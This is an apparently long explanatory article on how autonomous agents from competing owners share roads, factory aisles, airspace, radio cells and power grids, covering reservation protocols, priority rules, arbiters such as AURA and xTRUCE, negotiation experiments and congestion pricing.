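Here zᵢ is the robot's own opinion, zⱼ is the other robot's, and tanh is a function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. The first term pulls the opinion back towards zero, and the second pushes it away from the other robot's opinion. Suppose the opinions start at 0.01 and −0.01. The pull on each is 0.03 and the push is about 0.18, so the opinions move apart until they settle near 1 and −1, and the robots drive to different bays.

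If the opinions were exactly equal, the push would be zero and the robots would stay deadlocked. The proof therefore covers almost every starting point. Real robots have sensor noise, which should supply the small difference the method needs.

The push also has to exceed a critical strength. Below it, both opinions fade to zero and no roles emerge, so a designer can switch coordination off by weakening the push when the agents don't need it.

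Each robot estimates the other's opinion from its movement, so they do not have to send each other messages. On a motorway slip road, for example, a car travelling faster than the middle of its speed range probably intends to go first.

Qi and colleagues tested the method in three simulated settings. In the first, a car merged into a lane where another car was approaching. The other car either held a random fixed speed or used the same method with a random preference. The first car merged safely in all 100 trials against each type.

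In the second experiment, two robot arms on opposite sides of a table carried cubes across the same central space. Without a link between their opinions, the arms completed the task in 3 of 20 trials. With one arm as permanent leader, they completed it in only 11 because the follower kept waiting whenever something delayed the leader. With the opinion method, they completed it in all 20.

The third setting is closest to the Austin street. Two cars meet in a narrow corridor and one has to pull into a side space. In outcome A the first car gives way, and in outcome B the second does. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which both cars got through:

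| First car's strategy | Second car: always A | Second car: always B | Second car: closer car goes first | Second car: opinion method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| Always B | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Closer car goes first | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| Opinion method | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Given the 76%, a common rule may not be enough to solve the problem. Both cars followed the same rule, giving way to whichever was closer to the narrow part. But when they were almost equally close, noise and delay could lead them to different answers about which was closer. A rule that depends on a measurement works reliably only when the two cars' measurements agree.

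The 100% results depend on the other car always being willing to take part in some acceptable outcome. A car that has stopped to wait for remote staff may not do so. The two cars must also use the same definition of which outcomes are acceptable and how their roles fit together. Qi and colleagues compare this shared knowledge to traffic conventions, and rival carmakers would have to agree on it.

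The method handles two agents choosing between two options. With three agents, the equation no longer guarantees that they settle into complementary roles, so the proof would not cover the October standoff. Qi and colleagues simulated ten vehicles in something like a dense residential area, and all of them reached their goals, but the simulation assumed that each vehicle met at most one other at a time.

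The opinion method also has an incentive problem that the success rates don't measure, because a run counts as a success whichever car waits. A car that uses the method gives way to one that never yields, so a maker could program its cars never to yield and leave the waiting to its rivals' cars. If two makers did this, their cars would clash every time, like the pairs with a 0 in the table. The method helps cars that are programmed to resolve an encounter, but it does not settle which car ought to yield.

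Cars could agree on roles more directly by exchanging messages, in a fixed format or in natural language. Reservation systems set the order in which agents go before they meet.

### Reserving a factory aisle

Suppose robots from two vendors share an aisle that is 30 metres long and one robot wide, with a waiting bay beside each end. Robot A reaches the west end at time 0. Robot B reaches the east end 10 seconds later. Both travel at 1 metre a second, so each needs the aisle for 30 seconds.

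If the factory manager runs both robots from one central controller, the controller can use VDA 5050, a standard for messages between a controller and mobile robots of any make. It comes from the German car industry association VDA and the machinery association VDMA. The controller sends each robot a route as a list of points and the stretches between them, and marks the first part as released. The robot may drive only on the released part, and it stops at the last released point unless the controller releases more of the route.

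In the example, the crossing works like this:

1. The controller releases the whole aisle to robot A, but releases robot B's route only as far as the east waiting bay.
2. Robot A drives through and reports each point that it passes.
3. When robot A reports at 30 seconds that it has left the aisle, the controller releases the aisle to robot B.
4. Robot B, which has waited for 20 seconds, leaves the west end at 60 seconds.

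Releasing the aisle as a unit removes the hold-and-wait condition. A badly designed controller could instead release the western half to robot A and the eastern half to robot B. Every message would comply with the standard and both robots would obey, but they would block each other in the middle.

VDA 5050 lists detecting and resolving deadlocks among the controller's tasks but leaves the method to the controller's developer. The standard lets a controller give robots from several vendors permission to move, but the quality of the traffic plan depends on the controller.

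Some vendors supply their own fleet manager and will not hand over route planning. Open-RMF, an open-source project that grew out of work on hospital robots in Singapore, connects these fleet managers. Each uses software called a fleet adapter to enter its robots' intended routes and times in a shared schedule. When two entries conflict, the schedule notifies the fleets, which then negotiate.

Robot A plans to be in the aisle from 0 to 30 seconds and robot B from 10 to 40, so their times overlap. The fleet managers propose plans for both orders. If robot A goes first, robot B's manager responds with a plan in which robot B leaves the aisle at 60 seconds. If robot B goes first, robot A's manager responds with a plan in which robot A leaves at 70. Software called the judge compares the two pairs of plans. If the factory manager has set it to prefer the earliest finish, it puts robot A first.

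Fleet managers may know of options that a central controller would miss. If robot B can take another route that takes 45 seconds, its manager can offer to have it arrive at 55 seconds instead of 60. The manager does not have to reveal how its planner works or what else the robot has to do that day.

How much this achieves depends on how much control each vendor allows. Open-RMF can request a route change from a fleet that allows full control. It can only pause and resume the robots of a "traffic light" fleet, so robot B could wait but not take the detour. A "read only" fleet reports where its robots are going but accepts no requests, so every other fleet has to work around it. The project's documentation allows only one such fleet in a shared space, because deadlock would be very hard to avoid with two.

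A vendor can exploit the negotiation by never offering a detour or by overstating how long its robots need, so that other fleets make room. The factory manager can check the claimed times against the robots' actual crossing times and write penalties into the contracts. A fleet manager can also use both systems, controlling its own robots through VDA 5050 while taking part in Open-RMF's schedule.

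### Sharing drone flight plans before take-off

A delivery drone cannot wait indefinitely in the air for another to move, because its battery runs down. Competing operators therefore try to resolve conflicts before takeoff. The ASTM International standard F3548 defines how they do so without a central planner and without giving one company all the flight data.

Each operator uses a *service supplier*, which may be its own software or another company's. The supplier describes a planned flight as a series of blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. A shared directory records which suppliers have flights in which areas, but the suppliers keep the details.

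Suppose company A has reserved a block from 10:00 to 10:06, and company B wants to fly through it from 10:04 to 10:10.

1. Company B's supplier asks the directory who has plans in the area.
2. The directory points to company A's supplier.
3. Company B's supplier fetches the details from company A's supplier, together with the plan's current version number, and finds the two-minute overlap.
4. It delays the flight until 10:06, or chooses another height or route.
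5. It registers the new plan with the directory, together with the version numbers of all the plans it has checked.
6. The suppliers affected by the new plan receive a notice.

The directory does not give out version numbers to other suppliers, so a supplier can list one only if it has fetched the plan's details. The numbers also stop two companies from reserving the same block by acting at the same moment, because the directory accepts one registration before the other. If company C registered a flight in the same area while company B was still planning, company B's list would lack company C's version number. The directory would reject company B's registration, and its supplier would have to fetch the new plan and check again.

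Because each drone has its whole route reserved before it takes off, no drone hovers in one block while it waits for the next. But wind can still push a drone out of its blocks. Its supplier must then mark the flight as nonconforming and inform the other suppliers, and the drones may need sensors or a pilot's help to avoid each other. The reservations also do not protect drones from aircraft whose pilots do not use the system.

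Competing companies already fly this way in the United States. In July 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration authorised Wing and Zipline to deliver packages by drone in the same airspace near Dallas, beyond their pilots' sight. The companies share flight plans to keep their drones apart. In August 2025 the agency proposed general rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, including certification for companies that provide traffic-management services.

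EU Regulation 2021/664 has applied since January 2023 in areas that a member state designates as *U-space*. Drone operators there need an authorisation for each flight. Service providers must give priority to special operations such as police and rescue flights, and process other requests of equal priority in the order they arrive.

*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposes similar reservations for road junctions, which it divides into small tiles. An approaching car requests a crossing time from the junction's computer, which simulates the car's path and accepts the request if no other car has reserved the same tiles. This works well if every car can send requests, which human drivers cannot do. A narrow residential street has no such computer, but robotaxi companies could still copy the drone operators' arrangement by sharing a directory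 of narrow streets while each company keeps its own route data.

### Priority, first come first served, or auction

A reservation system still needs a rule for who gets the space, because the order affects how long robots wait. In the aisle example, robot B waits 20 seconds if robot A goes first, but robot A waits 40 seconds if robot B goes first, partly because the aisle stands empty until robot B arrives.

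Now suppose there is no detour, and that a robot with an urgent load costs its owner €2 for each second of delay, while a robot with an ordinary load costs €0.50. The table shows the total cost of waiting:

| Rule | Robot B has the urgent load | Robot A has the urgent load |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority for robot B | €20 | €80 |
| First come, first served | €40 | €10 |
| Auction | €20 | €10 |

*Fixed priority* works well only when the right robot has priority. *First come, first served* keeps the aisle busy and has the shortest total wait in this example, but it does not account for urgency. An *auction* does. When robot B has the urgent load, going first saves its owner €40 (20 seconds at €2), while going first would save robot A's owner only €20 (40 seconds at €0.50). If both bid these amounts, robot B wins.

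The auction's advantage depends on honest bids and on negotiation being less of a burden than the delay it prevents. Those conditions might be reasonable for two robots and €20. A car that meets another every few minutes would need to bid automatically, and its passenger would need to accept the charges.

The rules also differ in who has to wait. Under fixed priority, the same owner's robots always wait. If priority robots arrive at the aisle every 30 seconds, a robot without priority never gets in, even though there is no deadlock. Engineers call this *starvation*, and a common remedy is to raise a robot's priority as it waits.

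First-come, first-served allocation treats equal requests equally, but it favors operators that can book early. A drone company that plans its flights a day ahead can fill the best routes before a company that delivers hot food receives its orders, and can reserve slots it may not need. Limiting how far ahead operators may book, or charging for unused slots, reduces this advantage.

Auctions favour owners who can pay, but the payment can compensate the owner who waits. If the winner pays the losing bid, robot B's owner pays €20, which is what the wait costs robot A's owner. However, giving that money to robot A's owner creates a reason for them to bid more than €20 and hope to lose.

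When communication fails, fixed priority is the only one of the three that can keep working normally, provided each agent can see who has priority. For example, under California's Vehicle Code, when two vehicles meet on a slope too narrow for them to pass, the one going downhill must yield and, if necessary, reverse to a place where they can pass. Both drivers are on the same slope, so they are unlikely to disagree about which of them is going downhill. The rule doesn't settle who yields on a level street, where a road authority would need a sign giving one direction priority. Fixed priority also fails if the agent that has it cannot move, as happened with the robot arms when the leader was late.

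First come, first served needs a shared record of who came first. Without one, each agent relies on its own observations and can reach a different answer, like the cars that each judged the other to be closer and yielded. Under VDA 5050, a robot that loses contact with the controller finishes the part of its route that the controller has released, then stops. If robot A loses contact halfway through the aisle, it drives on to the end, but the controller receives no report that it has left, so robot B keeps waiting. This is safe, but work stops until somebody checks the aisle.

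The drone standard takes a similar approach when a supplier goes offline. Other suppliers may plan flights through space reserved for its flights that have not yet started, but must keep clear of those already in the air. An auction cannot continue without messages, so it needs one of the other rules as a fallback, and every owner must use the same fallback.

Expiry times on reservations can keep a lost message from blocking the aisle forever, but they are dangerous if a robot has broken down inside. If its reservation runs out after 60 seconds, the controller will send the next robot towards it. The controller should therefore cancel an expired reservation only if the robot has not yet entered the aisle. Otherwise, it should wait until a sensor or a person confirms that the aisle is empty.

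## Settling conflicting commands

Reservations suit agents that need a space for a known time. But many conflicts are over a setting that several agents can change every few seconds, such as a battery's output or a radio cell's power. An *arbiter* is a component between the agents and the infrastructure that accepts or rejects the changes they propose. It needs no information about how an agent arrived at a proposal, so it can treat a fixed rule, a learned policy and a language model alike.

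An arbiter works only if every command has to pass through it. A mobile operator or factory manager can arrange this, but a road authority cannot put an arbiter between a robotaxi's software and its brakes.

The simplest arbiter uses a fixed ranking of agents and, when two commands clash, follows the command from the higher-ranked agent. Wadud and colleagues point out that learning agents with competing objectives can reach unstable equilibria that fixed priority rules cannot resolve. Belter and Głąbowski add in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) that existing mechanisms in open radio networks may undo a change only after service has deteriorated.

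### Two agents in one radio cell

In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) built an arbiter called AURA and tested it with two agents that manage a single 5G cell. The cell has 51 resource blocks, which are units of radio capacity, and divides its traffic into two *slices*, each with a quota of blocks. The latency slice carries data that should arrive within 18 milliseconds, and the throughput slice should receive at least 8 megabits per second (Mbps). To save energy, a cap limits the total number of blocks in use. If the quotas add up to more than the cap, the equipment scales them down in proportion.

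Both agents follow fixed rules and act every 5 seconds:

- The *latency agent* adds 2 blocks to the latency slice's quota when the delay exceeds 18 milliseconds, and 2 to the throughput slice's quota when that slice gets less than 8 Mbps. When both slices are comfortably within target, it moves the quotas back towards their normal levels.
- The *energy agent* lowers the cap by 2 blocks when less than 72% of it is in use, and raises it by 2 when more than 92% is in use.

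Suppose a burst of traffic pushes the delay above 18 milliseconds. The latency agent adds blocks, which creates spare capacity. The energy agent treats spare capacity as waste, so it lowers the cap. Once the quotas exceed the cap, the equipment scales them down, the delay rises again, and the latency agent adds more blocks. Each agent follows its own rule correctly and has no information about the other.

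Delay makes this worse. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang estimate the loop delay at about 7 seconds, so an agent that acts every 5 seconds takes a second step before its measurements show the effect of the first. Their first proposition is that if the loop gain is above 1, the agents never settle and keep swinging by at least the size of one step times the number of steps taken before the effect is visible, here 2 blocks × 2 steps = 4 blocks. They only sketch the proof, and they did not measure the gain.

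### Three checks and a priority order

AURA accepts a proposal only if it passes three checks:

1. **Feasible result.** After the change, the quotas must add up to no more than the cap, the cap must not exceed 51 blocks, and the latency slice must keep a minimum quota.
2. **Minimum time between changes.** The setting must not have changed in the last 8 seconds.
3. **Minimum size of change.** The change must be at least 1 block.

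If proposals conflict, those that restore a missed latency target come first, then those that improve throughput, then those that save energy. AURA returns a rejected proposal with the check it failed, and the agent can propose again after taking new measurements.

The second proposition states that with these checks the changes eventually stop. The argument has three steps:

1. The 8-second wait is longer than the loop delay, so an agent's measurements show the last change to a setting before that setting can change again. This prevents the overshoot.
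2. Each accepted change improves the most important target that the system is missing, without spoiling a more important one that it is meeting.
3. The settings move in whole steps within a limited range, so there are only finitely many combinations, and the improvements must come to an end.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang do not claim that the end point is the best one, only that it is feasible.

The argument has a gap in its second step, because the feasibility check covers capacity and the minimum quota but not delay or throughput. Suppose the normal quota of 22 blocks gives a delay of 19 milliseconds, and a quota of 24 gives 12 milliseconds. The latency agent raises the quota to 24, measures a comfortably low delay and returns the quota to 22. The delay is then too high, so it raises the quota again. Each change passes all three checks, so the cycle can continue indefinitely. To reject the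 harmful reduction, the arbiter would have to predict the delay at each quota.

The waiting time also applies to each setting separately. If the latency agent changes a quota, the energy agent can change the cap a second later, using measurements from before the quota changed. Agents can therefore still react to out-of-date information about each other. The capacity limits are more reliable because AURA checks every change against them.

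### Results of the AURA experiment

The test used real 5G software with a simulated radio link. Each run lasted six minutes and included two 90-second periods in which the latency slice's traffic rose from 15 to 22 Mbps. Each of the four regimes had five runs. The table gives averages. Movement is measured in resource blocks and counted after the first 40 seconds. A violation is a measurement window in which a slice missed its target.

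| Regime | Movement of latency slice's quota | Movement of cap | Latency violations | Throughput violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas, no agents | 0 | 0 | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Latency agent only | 19.0 | 0 | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Both agents, no arbiter | 10.4 | 8.4 | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents with AURA | 1.4 | 0.4 | 92.9% | 0.3% |

With both agents running, AURA cut the cap's movement from 8.4 blocks to 0.4 and throughput violations from 40.2% to 0.3%. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude that the agents' interaction destabilised the cell and that arbitration removed the problem.

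The throughput figures do not support the first half of that conclusion. The throughput slice missed its target most often, in 55% of windows, when the latency agent ran alone. Adding the energy agent reduced the violations, so the interaction cannot have caused them. AURA did protect the throughput slice, but mainly from harm the latency agent caused on its own.

The latency agent's growing quota may not fully explain those violations. If that quota had reached all 51 blocks while the throughput slice kept its quota of 18 and the cap stayed at 48, scaling would have left the throughput slice about 12.5 blocks. In an earlier test with two phones, a phone with 13 blocks received 19.1 Mbps, more than twice the target. The earlier tests also showed that the simulator could starve one of two phones under heavy load. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang kept traffic lower in the main runs and measured low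 processor use, so the cause remains unclear.

The evidence about the cap is also incomplete. The latency agent cannot change the cap, so its row was certain to show 0. A fair comparison would need the energy agent running alone, which none of the four regimes tests. It might lower the cap by several blocks on its own.

The first proposition predicts that the cap will swing by at least 4 blocks with each disturbance. In the second period of heavy traffic and the minute after it, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five unarbitrated runs. Only one run reached 4 blocks, and a movement of 2 is a single step by the energy agent. The cap sometimes moved again, but these results do not show a sustained oscillation.

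The slice with top priority had the most latency violations under AURA. Noise in the simulated network accounts for much of this, since the delay exceeded 18 milliseconds in more than 80% of windows in every regime. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also ran the cell without agents, at the settings where AURA had settled, and measured a violation rate of 87.0%, about 6 percentage points lower than with AURA running. They tentatively attribute the difference to effects of live operation, such as frequent rewriting of the settings. With only five runs per regime, some of it may be chance.

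Those final settings also show how an arbiter can preserve a stalemate. The latency slice had a quota of 26 blocks, the throughput slice had 18, and the cap on their total was 44. The latency agent could not add 2 blocks because the quotas would then exceed the cap, and the energy agent could not lower the cap because the quotas already filled it. Seven of the cell's 51 blocks stayed out of use while the latency slice missed its target. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest letting an agent propose a larger quota and a higher cap as one change.

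AURA rejected 548 proposals in the five runs, or about one every three seconds. The capacity check rejected 537 of them (98%) as infeasible, and the waiting time rejected the other 11 for coming too soon. The minimum size never mattered, because both agents moved in steps of 2 blocks. The convergence argument relies on the waiting time, even though it caused few of the rejections. Runs with one check switched off at a time would show whether the waiting time is needed.

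It is also unclear whether the agents were worth having, since fixed quotas protected the throughput slice about as well as AURA did, with fewer latency violations and no movement. The agents' possible advantage is the lower cap, but the experiment did not measure energy use. It also did not test agents that learn or use a language model, although AURA's design allows for them.

### An arbiter that chooses the settings

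*xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids AURA's stalemate by having agents submit targets instead of settings. One agent might request 3 Mbps for certain users, while another requests that a cell draw no more than 53 watts. The arbiter then calculates all the settings together.

xTRUCE never relaxes physical limits or the operator's rules. If it cannot meet every target, it first minimises the shortfall in the operator's highest priority class. It then does the same for the next class, without giving up what it has achieved for the class above. Each agent learns which of its targets the arbiter missed, by how much, and which limits stood in the way.

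Xia and colleagues simulated four cells with 20 users and corrupted the agents' proposals to imitate language-model errors. When the equipment applied these proposals unchanged, its settings broke at least one physical limit in 85–99% of control periods. Scaling the settings down to fit the physical limits prevented this, but at least one protected user still fell below the guaranteed 2 Mbps in 65–92% of periods. xTRUCE never broke a physical limit or let a protected user fall below 2 Mbps.

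Feedback also helped real language models. Xia and colleagues tested two agents, one running on ChatGPT-5.6 and the other on Claude Sonnet 5. They gave the agents targets that the network could not meet and let them revise their requests. With xTRUCE's explanations, the agents' targets went unmet in 24% and 29% of rounds. When the agents received only a yes or no, or no feedback at all, their targets went unmet in 79–99% of rounds.

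However, xTRUCE needs a model of how each setting affects data rates, power use and interference. It assumes that interference stays at the level measured in the previous control period, and its guarantee covers only the limits in the model. Xia and colleagues also excluded simulated networks that could not physically reach the guaranteed rates. AURA's capacity check needs only addition, so it is easier to trust where the operator has no good model. However, it cannot find a better combination of settings.

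### Compromise on a power grid

On a power grid, a compromise between two conflicting commands is often possible. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to reach a compromise on a simulated local grid with two diesel generators, three solar plants and two batteries.

The cost agent minimises cost, and the resilience agent builds up reserves in case of an outage. At 7 p.m., when electricity is expensive, the cost agent would ideally run the diesel generators at their full 0.6 megawatts (MW) and discharge the batteries at 0.34 MW. The resilience agent would ideally save the diesel and charge the batteries at 0.34 MW.

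Both agents run on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but an optimisation tool calculates the power settings. It first finds each agent's ideal settings. The model then chooses how far to compromise, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tool works out the least harmful concession of that size. The model also writes a message to the other agent but keeps its reasoning private. The agents can therefore bargain without revealing their objectives, which matters when different companies own them.

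In *direct negotiation*, the two agents exchange offers. In *mediation*, a third agent collects their proposals and suggests compromises. In the *fixed procedure*, a formula takes a weighted average of the proposals in each round and gives more weight to an agent that has moved towards the previous average:

weight = distance from the agent's opening proposal to the last average ÷ distance from its current proposal to the last average

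Suppose the cost agent opens with 0.6 MW of diesel power and the resilience agent with 0, for an average of 0.3 MW. If the cost agent then comes down to 0.5 MW, its distance from that average shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, so its weight becomes 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5. The resilience agent stays at 0 with a weight of 1. The new average is (1.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 2.5 = 0.3 MW, so the cost agent loses nothing by conceding. Without the weights, the average would have fallen to 0.25 MW.

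The table shows average scores over 20 trials, where 1 is the best possible result for an agent and 0 the worst:

| Arrangement | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Plain average of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three arrangements did better than the plain average because the agents traded. The batteries mattered more than the diesel generators to the cost agent's objective, so that agent gave up most of the diesel power and kept some battery discharge.

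Poudel and colleagues found that direct negotiation led to efficient outcomes, in which neither agent could gain without a loss to the other. But the results varied widely between trials and were often lopsided. More structure made them more consistent and fairer, but somewhat less efficient. The averages do not show the gain in fairness, since the two agents' average results are furthest apart under mediation. They judge fairness trial by trial, however, and lopsided results in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

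In the one trial of each arrangement described in detail, direct negotiation reached agreement in 5 rounds and mediation in 9. The fixed procedure reached no agreement within the 10-round limit, because the resilience agent would not accept any battery discharge and reduced its flexibility from 0.3 to 0.02. The formula's last average then became the decision. Real equipment needs a default like this, but an agent that does better under the default than under a deal has little reason to concede.

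The study covers a single hour with synthetic data, and the same language model played both sides. The cost agent's instructions warned that it would be excluded in future if the two sides did not agree within 10 rounds, but a system operator may not have that power over a company's agent. Averaging works only where intermediate settings are safe, which is usually true of power levels. But if one command is to pass an obstacle on the left and the other is to pass it on the right, averaging them would steer into the obstacle.

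### Who sets the priorities

Under AURA, each proposal carries its own priority class, so an owner could label every request as restoring latency to gain priority. xTRUCE prevents this by having the operator assign classes that no agent can change, but this requires an operator with authority over everyone involved.

Britain's power grid has no single operator. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances supply and demand for the whole country, while local network operators keep their own lines within limits, often with automatic controllers. *Primacy Rules Framework* (2025), from the network companies' trade association, ENA, explains how their actions can cancel each other out. Suppose NESO pays a generator on a local line already at its limit to produce 10 MW more. The local controller protects the line by cutting another generator's output by 10 MW, and the country gets no extra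 power.

ENA compared the cost of giving priority to each side and found that the better choice depends on how NESO's command would affect the power line involved. If the command would push the line towards its limit, the local operator should have priority. In one such case, that costs about £26 million a year, compared with £40 million if NESO has priority. If the command would relieve the line, NESO should have priority, and the local controller should not give the freed capacity to other generators. Those generators might be entitled to compensation, so the priority rule also affects who pays.

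NESO already uses a priority procedure in a scheme that pays homes and businesses to change when they use power. Under NESO's *Demand Flexibility Service Procurement Rules* (2026), in force since 18 May, it works like this:

1. NESO sends each local operator a list of the participating meters in its area.
2. The local operator has until 11 a.m. on the next working day to report the risk that each meter will conflict with its own needs.
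3. NESO decides which meters to exclude, and for how long.

If the local operator's report does not arrive in time, the meters may take part, though newly registered meters must first complete a waiting period. This default keeps a slow local operator from blocking the national service, but a lost report could let NESO's commands overload a local line.

Elexon, which coordinates Britain's flexibility markets, is still examining competing instructions and the rules for which operator takes priority, according to Energy Live News' *Elexon resets flexibility market plan* (2026).

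### False declarations

An arbiter that accepts agents' statements gives their owners a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the arbiter uses the weighted average, one agent's true ideal is 0.5 MW of diesel power, and the other agent stays at 0. If the first agent opens at 0.5 and stays there, the result is 0.25 MW. If it opens at 0.6 and then "concedes" to 0.5, the result is 0.3 MW, as calculated earlier.

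An agent can also gain by exaggerating its request under xTRUCE, even though false proposals cannot break the system's safety limits. Within a priority class, the arbiter minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls. If two agents with equal weight share 10 Mbps and request 8 and 6, each falls 2 short, so the first gets 6 and the second gets 4. If the second agent requests 10 instead, each falls 4 short, so the first gets 4 and the second gets 6.

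Power companies have made false declarations to a grid operator even without AI agents. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, found that an EDF company had submitted inflated limits on the power one of its plants could provide, which sometimes led the grid operator to spend money unnecessarily. EDF had not expected this to raise the overall cost of balancing the grid. In another case, Ofgem said that ESB Independent Generation Trading and Carrington Power had admitted breaking the rules inadvertently. Each case ended in a £6 million payment. An arbiter therefore needs to guard against mistaken declarations as well as dishonest ones.

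Declarations are easiest to check when they concern something measurable. AURA writes the quotas itself, so an agent cannot understate how many blocks it will take. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest comparing the declared effect of each change with the observed one and isolating agents whose declarations prove false. It is much harder to verify an agent's urgency or what demand would have been without its intervention. NESO pays for changes from an estimated baseline, so a customer could profit by using extra power beforehand to raise the estimate. Its rules prohibit this and require the companies that enrol customers to look for signs of it.

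### When the arbiter fails

Every command passes through the arbiter, so its failure can affect every agent at once. A backup running the same software may not help. On 28 August 2023, Britain's flight-plan system received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, which included a waypoint in North Dakota with the code DVL. The software matched the code to Deauville in France, which also uses DVL, and calculated that the flight would leave British airspace before entering it. The main system shut itself down to keep bad data from air traffic controllers. The backup then processed the same plan and also shut down, about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

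According to the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), manual processing after the system shut down reduced capacity from about 800 flight plans an hour to 60. The failure affected more than 700,000 people, although the review found no safety incidents resulting directly from it. The shutdown preserved a safety property but stopped most of the system's work. An arbiter could instead reject only the faulty proposal and process the rest.

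An arbiter can also approve a change correctly but apply it too late. In October 2025, Amazon's cloud service had three independent components that updated a database's internet addresses. One checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but was then delayed. By the time it applied its plan, another component had installed a newer one, which it overwrote. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan, which removed all the addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that the automation could not repair the damage, so staff had to intervene.

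AURA's accepted changes took about a quarter of a second to reach the equipment, and a busy arbiter could take much longer. The arbiter should therefore check the state again when it applies a change, or attach a version number as the drone directory does. Belter and Głąbowski propose going further by recording the assumptions behind each accepted decision, so the system can review the decision when an assumption stops being true.

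xTRUCE has a fallback for late calculations. If it runs out of time, it can use a checked standby action, repeat the last action if that still meets the limits, or apply a conservative baseline. In a test with a real radio cell, 58 of 540 calculations missed the deadline of a tenth of a second, and the fallback always supplied a permitted action. In simulation, the share of periods with a new result in time fell to 71% with six cells and 30 users.

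This fallback runs inside the arbiter, so it would stop working if the arbiter crashed. The equipment also needs its own safe settings to apply when commands stop arriving. In the AURA cell, these could be the fixed quotas, which kept throughput violations at 0.6% with no agents running.

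## Pricing shared capacity and checking for collusion

An arbiter cannot help where the system operator has no control over the agents' commands, as on a public street. A price leaves each decision to the agent but changes what the decision costs the agent's owner. If the price of an action equals the cost it imposes on others, an agent that serves only its owner will still take that cost into account.

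### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou published the classic example of congestion in 1920. Two roads lead from one town to another. The long road always takes an hour. The short road's travel time in hours equals the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do and an hour if all do.

The short road is never slower than the long one, so every driver takes it and the trip averages 60 minutes. If half the drivers took the long road instead, their trip would still take 60 minutes, but the others would need only 30, for an average of 45. Nobody would be worse off. This split wouldn't last on its own, because any driver on the long road could save half an hour by switching.

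If a share x of drivers use the short road, they take x hours each and the rest take 1 hour. The average is then x² + (1 − x) hours, which is lowest, at 45 minutes, when x is ½. At that point, one more driver on the short road slightly delays everyone else on it, and the extra driver bears none of those delays, which add up to half an hour.

With a toll worth half an hour, the short road costs x + ½ hours in time and money together, which equals the long road's 1 hour when x is ½. No driver then gains by switching, and the average trip takes 45 minutes.

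The drivers gain nothing, however, if the road authority keeps the revenue, because those on the short road save 30 minutes but pay a toll worth 30 minutes. If the authority shares the revenue equally among the drivers on both roads, each gains the equivalent of 15 minutes.

### Tolls that make traffic worse

A toll that suits one network can harm another. Suppose the authority widens the short road so that it takes 40 minutes however many drivers use it. If the old toll stays, drivers treat it as equivalent to 30 extra minutes, so they all take the long road, which takes 60 minutes. Without the toll, they would average 40 minutes. Brown and Marden (2024), in *Studies on Robust Social Influence Mechanisms*, prove that fixed tolls carry this risk unless they depend on information about the whole network.

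A *marginal-cost toll* varies with traffic and charges each car for the delay it causes to others. On the widened road it would fall to zero. If all drivers value time equally, it produces the best split on any network. But a €10 toll is worth half an hour to a passenger who values an hour at €20, and only ten minutes to one who values it at €60. If everyone valued an hour at €60, a €10 toll would leave five-sixths of the drivers on Pigou's short road, and the trip would average about 52 minutes. Brown and Marden show that marginal-cost tolls can make congestion worse when the authority does not know how much drivers value their time.

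### The price of anarchy

The *price of anarchy* is the total cost in equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that a planner could achieve. In Pigou's example it is 60/45, or 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that it never exceeds 4/3 under two conditions:

- The travel time on each road is a linear function of its traffic, ax + b, where a and b are not negative.
- Each user controls a negligible part of the traffic.

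The bound doesn't depend on the shape of the network or the number of starting points and destinations. The first condition is unrealistic, because real roads slow down more sharply as they fill. Transport engineers often use formulas in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) gives a bound of about 2.15 for these formulas. The bound grows without limit as the delay curves get steeper.

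These are worst cases, and real networks seem to do much better. *When is selfish routing bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) reports a ratio of about 1.005 for a standard model of the roads in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, under median traffic. It also cites a study of commuting students in Singapore, with an upper estimate of 1.11 to 1.22. For a large class of travel-time formulas, the paper proves that the ratio approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic. Heavy traffic is still slow, but even a planner with full control could hardly improve drivers' routes. A toll might still help by persuading some people not to travel, but the model can't show this because it assumes a fixed number of trips.

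The second condition may fail for robotaxis, because a company bears the delays that its own cars cause one another. Suppose two companies each own half the cars on Pigou's roads, and each minimises the average time of its own fleet. Without a toll, each sends two-thirds of its cars down the short road, and the average trip takes 47 minutes. With a toll worth half an hour, each sends only a third of its cars that way, which is too few, and the average is again 47 minutes. The right toll would be worth 15 minutes. An authority that charged fleets and private drivers the same amount would therefore charge at least one group the wrong toll.

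### A new road that slows everyone

The mathematician Dietrich Braess found in 1968 that adding a road can make every trip longer. Suppose two routes lead from a suburb to a city. The first starts with a narrow road, where the travel time in hours equals the share of drivers who use it, and ends with a wide road that always takes an hour. The second starts with a wide road and ends with a narrow one. Half the drivers take each route, and every trip takes 90 minutes.

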